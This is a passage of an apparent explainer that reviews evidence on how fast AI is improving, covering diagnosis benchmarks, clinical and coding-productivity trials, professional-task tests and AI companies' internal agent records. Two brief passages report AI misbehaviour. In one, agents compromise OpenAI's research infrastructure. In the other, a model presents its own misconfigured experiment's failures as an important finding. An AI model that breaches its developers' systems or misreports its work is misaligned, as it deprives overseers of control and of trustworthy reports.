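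The emergency cases address a different objection, that all the patients in the journal's cases had something seriously or unusually wrong with them. The preprint therefore couldn't show how well the system would diagnose common illnesses, or how often it would find a disease in a healthy person. Microsoft took the second set from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of emergency-department records from a Boston hospital. The doctors did better on these more ordinary patients than on the journal's cases, while the AI did about as well on both.

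In the simulation, the doctors couldn't see or examine anyone, and they had to match the diagnosis someone else had recorded. Their score of 47% therefore doesn't mean that doctors misdiagnose half of their emergency patients. The AI worked under the same rules, but the doctors had to work without most of what they normally rely on, while a language model always works from text alone.

### The model and the system around it

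The figures for the very hard cases barely changed between the two versions, although OpenAI had released much stronger models in between. The preprint's highest figure, 85.5%, is above the new 83%, but the two may come from different set-ups. For the 85.5%, several panels worked separately and another panel chose among their answers. Scores may also be unable to rise much further, because the automatic judge sometimes rejects a correct diagnosis and some cases may be impossible to solve from the text.

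Costs may have changed more than accuracy. In the preprint, the cheaper setting reached 79.9% accuracy at $2,396 a case, about a fifth less than the doctors' $2,963. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the new system's cost at between a third and a half of the doctors'. If Microsoft used the same price list both times, the system's cost per case has fallen sharply while its accuracy has stayed level.

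To see what the models alone contributed, one needs results from the same simple prompt. The preprint has them.

| Set-up in the 2025 preprint | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with the panel and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy by 29 points. Adding the panel to o3 raised it by another 3 points, which was not statistically significant, but cut the cost of testing by 40%. With several panels, the gain was 7 points, which was significant. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the model, while the panel produced most of the savings. IT之家 reports that the underlying models also accounted for much of the improvement in the *Science* results, and that the panel amplified it. The best results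 came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

MAI-DxO's panel added an average of 11 points across all the models tested, and it helped weaker models more. Because a good system makes up for some of an older model's weaknesses, its scores understate how much newer models have improved. If GPT-4o had gained the average amount, MAI-DxO's score would have risen by about 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the models' own scores rose by 29.

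o3 also spent nearly three times as much on tests as GPT-4o. Nori and colleagues found that stronger models generally considered more diseases and ordered more tests to rule them out. But the panel with a budget matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost, so most of that extra testing wasn't necessary.

### Actors and real records

Other comparisons with doctors resemble a consultation more closely in some respects. Google tested AMIE, a language model it had trained for medical conversation, against 20 primary care doctors. In 159 scenarios, actors playing patients described their symptoms by text chat to either AMIE or one of the doctors. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects, including diagnostic accuracy, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, many of which concerned manner. Text chat suits a language model, and few of the doctors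 would normally have met a new patient that way.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used real patients' records instead. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, they gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 patients from the hospital's emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that they graded its diagnoses at three points, from the first assessment by a nurse to admission. Two experienced doctors also made diagnoses from the same records, and the doctors who graded the answers didn't know which came from the model.

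The model's advantage was largest at the first assessment, when a diagnosis had to be guessed from a few lines of text. The model was right or very nearly right in 67% of cases and the better of the two doctors in 55%, a figure that Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) also gives. The difference was nine patients. By the time patients were admitted, the model had reached about 82% and the doctors 70% and 79%, but the sample was too small to separate these scores reliably.

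This is stronger evidence than the journal cases, since nobody had selected these patients for being puzzling or tidied up their records. But the doctors in the comparison were giving second opinions from written records, whereas the patients' own doctors could see how ill someone looked and had written the notes that the model read.

### Doctors with a model at hand

Hospitals are unlikely to let a model diagnose patients by itself, so it matters more in practice whether doctors diagnose better with a model's help. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage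 points higher than the doctors without it.

The doctors with access thus achieved about an eighth of the possible gain. Many of them asked GPT-4 narrow questions, as they would a search engine, instead of pasting in the whole case. Others kept their first diagnosis when GPT-4 gave a different one.

A Google team had found a larger benefit a year earlier with a model trained for diagnosis. Twenty clinicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each of 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their lists included the right one in 36% of cases without help, 44% with a search engine and 52% with the model. The model's own lists included it in 59%. With the model's help, the clinicians closed about two thirds of the gap between their unaided score and the model's, perhaps because the model had already received the entire case and they only had to read its list and ask it questions.

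Training also seems to matter. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of instruction in using language models before their trial. Those with GPT-4o then scored 71%, compared with 43% for those with ordinary resources. In a related trial by the same group, doctors who received only sound advice from the model scored 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors on half of the cases scored 73%. So doctors may ignore a model's correct advice and follow its errors, and better models remedy only the second problem.

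### Clinics in Nairobi

All of those doctors were working on written cases. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tried a language model with patients at its clinics. Its tool, AI Consult, was built on GPT-4o and ran in the background while clinicians filled in the patient's record. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for a minor one and red for something the clinician had to read before going on, but the clinician always made the decision.

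Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of more than 5,000 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

At first, many clinicians left red warnings unresolved. Penda then appointed people to encourage use of the tool, coached individual clinicians and measured how they responded. In the group with the tool, the share of visits that ended with a red warning still showing fell from 35–40% to about 20%. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from how people used it.

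Fewer errors in patient records do not necessarily mean healthier patients. When the clinics followed up, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, as might be expected when most primary care patients get better anyway. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it made the model and was a partner in the study.

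### Members of the public

Many people consult chatbots about their health without a doctor. According to The Decoder, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced chat services for health questions. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well consulting a chatbot works in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026.

Each participant received a scenario written by doctors, such as one in which a young man develops a sudden, terrible headache on a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

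The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, mainly because people left out important symptoms. The participants then had to pick the right suggestion from among several, and often they did not. Accuracy fell by roughly 25 points when participants described the symptoms to the model and by another 35 when they used its answers. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

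Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient, and these simulated users did clearly better than the real ones. This matters for SDBench because its gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately and in clinical language, while a frightened patient with a poor memory is much harder to get information from. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes MAI-DxO deciding what to ask about a patient's history. That might repair part of the first loss, since users often don't know what to mention, but it would do nothing for the second.

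According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. The company has given no start date.

These trials tested older models. GPT-4o was 21 months old when *Nature Medicine* published the Oxford results, and OpenAI had first released a version of o1 19 months before *Science* published the emergency-department study. Today's models may get more information from their users, but these trials can't show whether they do. A trial of today's models will also describe an earlier generation by the time it is published.

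### A trial that followed the patients

The strongest medical evidence for any kind of AI concerns a technology other than frontier models. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their breast X-rays read either by two radiologists, the standard practice, or by radiologists with AI support. The AI rates how suspicious each image looks, so that one radiologist can read the low-risk images and two can read the rest.

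Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the reading workload. Cancers found between screenings, which are often dangerous, were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The software in this trial is a specialised system trained on mammograms. It can't discuss a symptom or read a patient's notes, so its success is not evidence of how fast frontier models are improving. The trial does show roughly how long it takes to gather good evidence. Recruitment began in 2021, and the researchers had to wait two years after each woman's screening to count the cancers that both methods had missed, so studies like this one can't show a doubling time of a few months.

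### Whether the pace has changed

Hardly any of these studies used the same test twice. The table below shows how the odds of a right answer grew in the few that allow a comparison of two general models. The MedQA odds are corrected for lucky guesses, and the HealthBench odds are points earned divided by points missed. For the row on lists of diagnoses, the Boston researchers compared o1-preview with earlier results for GPT-4 on 70 of the journal's cases.

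| Test | Models | Period | Rise in score | Odds multiplied by, per seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4 to o1-preview | March 2023 to September 2024 | 81% to 96% | 2.0 |
| Lists of possible diagnoses | GPT-4 to o1-preview | March 2023 to September 2024 | 73% to 89% | 1.5 |
| SDBench, simple prompt | GPT-4o to o3 | May 2024 to April 2025 | 49% to 79% | 2.3 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4o to o3 | August 2024 to April 2025 | 32% to 60% | 2.8 |
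| HealthBench | o3 to GPT-5 | April to August 2025 | 60% to 67% | 1.7 |

Models improved at diagnosis at rates similar to those for science questions and software, where scores on most tests doubled or tripled over the same period. Progress in diagnosis apparently hasn't lagged, although a computer can't check a diagnosis the way it checks a program.

The table shows faster growth from 2024 to 2025 than before, but this may come from differences between the tests. The earlier figures are from an exam and lists of diagnoses, and the later ones are from conversations and stepwise cases. HealthBench is the only test with more than two dates, and its early growth rate depends on how GPT-3.5 Turbo is dated. If the model is dated to its release in March 2023, the odds of success would be growing 1.5-fold per seven months up to GPT-4o, about half the later pace. OpenAI updated the model until January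 2024, and if HealthBench used that last version, the early rate would be 2.5-fold, nearly as fast as the later one.

AI models are much better at medical diagnosis than they were in 2023, and there is good evidence that they improved steadily and rapidly up to 2025. The studies give no reliable sign that progress accelerated, but they don't rule it out. The two sets of MAI-DxO results are the only comparison that reaches into 2026. Their scores on the hard cases are flat, but the benchmark is near its ceiling and the two sets may have used different settings.

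Better data would be cheap to collect. Nori and colleagues ran 15 models through SDBench with the same simple prompt, but 13 of them came out in the first half of 2025, so the results show differences between companies more than change over time. They estimated that running a model costs about $0.15 a case, or less than $50 for all 304 cases. At that price, someone could test every frontier model since GPT-4, though they would need a steady supply of new cases to replace those that the models might have seen in training.

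## Experiments with real work

In several of the medical trials, a capable model helped its users much less than expected from its own scores. In 2025, METR found a wider gap among programmers, who worked more slowly with AI tools.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI.

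Many such studies count the code changes people finish, a number that can rise simply because people using AI split their work into smaller pieces. Fixing the tasks in advance avoids this problem.

On tasks assigned by coin flip to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their own working times. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it wasn't, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

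The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, this means they believed it took 1 hour 36 minutes with AI, when it actually took about 2 hours 23 minutes. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning for forecasts, and they were further off, predicting savings of nearly 40%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Their mistake is also a reason to be cautious when staff at AI companies estimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

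Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. They also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, where they needed the least help.

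The result applies to the tools of early 2025. One participant, who works on the website LessWrong's code, wrote a few months later in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that a slowdown was believable at the time but "much much harder to believe now".

### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, along with its reasons for not trusting them.

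| Developers | AI tools | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The bigger problem was that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

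Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. AI would save 21.5% of the total time. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial because they would be painful to do without AI, the measured saving is only 5%.

The bias gets worse as models improve, because people then lose more if the coin flip assigns them to work without AI. A series of such trials could show a constant speed-up even while the true speed-up was growing fast. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

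An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour large speed-ups, so the 20% figure is a test of how much selection could matter, not a best guess.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". This is a stronger claim than the February update made, which called the data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. A speed-up is believable, since the known biases mostly hide one, but the trial gives no usable estimate of its size.

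### The same task with an older and a newer model

One alternative METR listed in February was to give everyone the same task. It piloted a version in which everyone also had AI, and published the results on 30 November as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

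People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This design is better suited to measuring the pace of gains. A trial that compares AI with no AI measures how useful AI is at one date, so measuring progress requires comparing two trials. The change from +19% to −18% in the table above reflects better models, but also different tasks, lower pay and the loss of six developers. In the pilot, only the model differed. Participants did not have to give up AI and could not hold back tasks.

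Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6. A 1.8-fold gain every four months would mean a doubling in a little under five months, close to the recent doubling times of METR's time horizon. But one pair of models can't establish a rate. Fable is also a higher tier than Opus, so some of the gain may come from the change in tier and would not recur.

The figure also depends on the end point used for the comparison. Work on a program's speed often brings large gains early and small ones later. If people with Opus 4.6 made little progress in their last few hours, people with a slightly better model could reach the same point much sooner. The task also has a clear, measurable goal, and AI does best on that kind of work. METR calls the experiment a pilot, and the 1.8 figure is better evidence that the method works than of a general speed-up.

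### Nineteen days without Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) made a very different comparison of models and found almost no effect. It used a natural experiment that began on 12 June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 until 1 July. Developers had started using the model only three days earlier. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Opus 4.8, the strongest model still available to most of the Fable 5 users, scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro.

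Her main measure was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that the project accepted, or merged, within seven days. That share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 made no clear difference either.

But this measure had almost no room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in these projects mostly means the author was satisfied, which is a much lower bar than the maintainer reviews in METR's study of AI patches.

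The number of merged pull requests is more informative, because it has no ceiling. Across six upgrades, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. If a new model had nearly doubled their speed and they had kept doing the same kind of work for the same hours, the increase should have been far larger.

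People may have done different work after an upgrade. A pull request can be one line or a whole feature, and someone with a better model may attempt harder changes or stop earlier. The upgrades were also smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and Hua looked only at the first week after each. Her data are good evidence that the upgrades didn't quickly produce many more merged changes, but a count of changes isn't enough to support the title's claim that no more work got done.

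### Meeting a professional standard

Other researchers give a model a whole job and ask whether the result is good enough to use. In October 2026 Epoch AI tried this on its own work. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt, with no human help.

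*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI staff marked the models' work against the requirements they would set for a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

Some of the mistakes were errors of judgment that no test would have caught. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to work from but produced a chart too crowded to read. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

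None of the six models that Hong tested in November, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard either. Because every model failed, this pass-or-fail standard can't show how much closer the newest ones came to meeting it.

The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the institute now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score on the rest will understate the models' progress.

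OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take these professionals an average of seven hours each. Experts in the same field compare a model's work with a human's without being told which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which they judge its work better or equally good.

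On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the best model in October 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the experts in 47.6% of comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score 50% plus half the share of ties, so Opus 4.1 was slightly further from parity than its score suggests. The scores of OpenAI's own models rose roughly linearly from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but that trend is based on only a few models over 15 months.

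The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, is a much harder test. It uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and counts a project as automated only if human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. According to figures a reader posted under the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Nearly half of the failures fell below a professional standard, and over a third were incomplete or unusable files.

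Both sets of results date from the time of GPT-5, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the results are starting points for a trend. They also depend greatly on which jobs were chosen. Models of about the same generation matched professionals on nearly half of one set of paid work but on about one project in forty of another.

### Why better scores may not mean more work done

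GDPval's instructions contain everything the model needs to know, which makes its tasks easier than ordinary work in an important way. Performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of that context. An employee usually has to find out what the client wants, which file is current and what the team tried last year. Getting better at carrying out clear instructions therefore helps a model little in jobs where most of the effort is working out what to do.

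Someone also has to check the result. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and that giving it to a model and checking the output takes 30 minutes. If the output is unusable, the person does the whole task anyway. With a 10% chance of usable output, the task takes 138 minutes on average, longer than without AI. At 25% the person breaks even, at 50% the average is 90 minutes and at 90% it is 42. However good the model gets, the average can't fall below 30 minutes unless checking becomes quicker or the person trusts the model enough to skip it.

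Few jobs are done when only most of their parts are right, and the risk of failure grows with the number of requirements, as it does with the number of steps in a long task. A model with a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% it would do so 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern fits Epoch AI's experience. A model can improve at such a task for a long time without saving an employer the work, and then take it over within a few releases.

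Even real time savings from AI may be worth less than they seem. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much faster people do their tasks) and value (what they or their team would find valuable). Someone who uses AI to build a tool in an hour instead of a day has worked about eight times as fast, but the value gained is much smaller if nobody would have thought the tool worth a day's work.

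The effect on a person's total output depends on the rest of the job as well. A July note by METR (2026) gives a formula for a researcher who divides their time between coding and other work:

U = [β · g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

U is the factor by which total output rises, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. The exponent depends on σ, which measures how easily extra code can replace other work. At σ = 0 it can't replace any, because every project needs the two in fixed proportions. For someone who used to spend half their time coding, the formula gives these results (at σ = 1, it becomes g^β):

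| Speed-up in coding | Total output, σ = 0 | Total output, σ = 1 | Total output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 8 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.5 times |
| 16 times | 1.9 times | 4 times | 8.5 times |

Coding speed doubles from each row to the next. In the first column of results, the gains in output shrink towards zero and total output never doubles. In the last column, output nearly doubles with each row. METR doesn't know which value of σ is right for AI research, so it calculates the effect for a range of values.

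## AI companies' own records

METR has to guess how easily extra code can replace other research work because only a few companies have the evidence. These companies can see what their researchers ask agents to do, how often the agents succeed, and how good their unreleased models are. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Google published some of this information, and Anthropic let METR examine its own.

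### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the median member of its research organisation used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median user's daily use was worth more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth's more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, whereas before June their total running time was less than people's working time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use in November at $23,000 a day.

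Spending and running time are poor measures of results, since an agent can work for eight hours on an approach that fails. The number of experiments per researcher is not much better. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, which may explain some of the increase.

That summer's events show that activity at an AI company can stay nearly level while progress slows. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted work on its strongest model, Astra, for a second time. Over the next week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but total use hardly changed because researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop.

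Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people asked those questions instead.

The most useful figures are success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November sequel with the same main title as the earlier paper, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March.

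### How a request becomes a success or a failure

These tasks come from researchers' everyday work with agents and were not designed as a test. OpenAI explained in September that an AI classifier later examines each session, estimates how long the task would have taken a person, and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

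Leaving out uncertain sessions could greatly distort the measured success rate. If three in ten sessions were uncertain and agents succeeded in 46% of the rest, the true rate across all sessions could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The uncertain sessions are unlikely to be typical, because a failed program is easier to recognise than a bad research idea.

Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks only because the intern works under human direction.

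The mix of tasks also changed. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the work was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August all categories had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the work.

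Agents' average success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if tasks they already do well become a larger share of requests. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. If these rates stayed fixed while checks grew from 10% of requests to 40%, with coding tasks making up the rest, the average would rise from 30% to 47%. Sorting tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because a three-hour check and a three-hour coding task fall in the same group.

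The bias can also understate improvement. People who come to trust an agent give it harder work, so its average success rate can stay flat even as it gets better at every kind of request. OpenAI says that researchers are delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which suggests this is happening, but the combined effect of the two biases on the rise from 23% to 46% is unknown. Rerunning a fixed sample of old requests with each new model would separate improvements in the agent from changes in the requests.

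### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasters should now work from records like these instead of benchmarks. He converts ECI scores into time horizons in METR's units and compares them with the companies' figures. For matched models, the benchmark horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. When he uses the benchmark frontier on 1 September, which he puts at 26.7 hours, the ratios are 133 and 177.

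Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. So according to Naam's reading of the Gemini 4 data, Google's agents are slightly less reliable on real work than OpenAI's, though the two companies may define tasks and success differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It found that some components were becoming automated but people remained involved.

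Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. He thinks tests that a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks, while real work is messier, and he doesn't accuse METR of dishonesty.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what Naam compares. The table adds METR's November result to his ratios, on the assumption that he used the same 12 minutes in both comparisons and that success declines with task length as it did for GPT-5.

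| Benchmark figure | Success rate | Benchmark horizon | OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's frontier for 1 September | 80% | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| Naam's estimate for matched models | 80% | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33 |
| METR's new suite, best public model | 80% | about 5 hours | 12 minutes | 25 |
| METR's new suite, best public model | 50% | 27 hours | about 2 hours 20 minutes | 12 |

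The ratio of 133 is mainly evidence against the extrapolation. METR's later result was about five hours, which suggests that 26.7 hours was several times too high even as a prediction of METR's own benchmark. The gap of 12 to 33 times is harder to dismiss.

### Why the gap is so large

One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI and METR use different people's working time as the unit. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own software such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, a horizon of 2 hours 20 minutes corresponds to between 12 and 42 hours in METR's units, a range that includes METR's 27 hours. OpenAI says only that the classifier estimates the time "a human" would take, so a difference in units may explain nearly all of the gap at 50% or none of it.

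Real requests also include impossible ones, whereas METR tries to remove impossible tasks. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't there, or to get a result that the data don't support. Such requests hardly affect the 50% horizon but greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which makes the 80% horizon five to six times shorter on GPT-5's curve. If 17% are impossible, the horizon is nearly halved again. At 20% it disappears, since even a perfect agent would barely reach 80%.

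Much of the gap may still be a real difference in ability. METR's tasks come with full instructions, while a researcher's request often depends on things the agent hasn't been told. METR's November results support Naam, since models did worse on its costlier tasks and at designing evaluations. Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand 27-hour research projects to an agent.

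His claim about growth is weaker. Between March and October, the odds of success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks rose 2.9-fold, from 0.30 to 0.85, about the same rate as on GPQA's science questions. On GPT-5's curve, this means the 50% horizon grew from about 40 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every four months or slightly less. METR estimates 3.6 months from its benchmark.

At 50% success, OpenAI's record is compatible with METR's pace, though at a much lower level. The 12-fold gap is between three and four doublings, or about 13 months at METR's rate. Naam's slower growth is based on only four months of data at 80% success, where a two-point change in the share of hopeless requests can halve the horizon. But the shift towards monitoring may have inflated the rise from 23% to 46%, so the agreement with METR could also be partly luck.

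### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI, but its success rates rise faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which is a ninefold increase in the odds of success. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the same training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic released these figures days after filing to go public, and nobody outside the company had audited them.

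The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Staff surveys are no more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had based partly on a survey of how employees used its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions, their framing, and METR's earlier findings that people judge such gains badly.

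### METR's assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on training computation, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

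METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but the finding covers only work with a clear specification.

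METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October, not 80% of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

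The help is mostly ordinary. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

### A faster trend or a single jump

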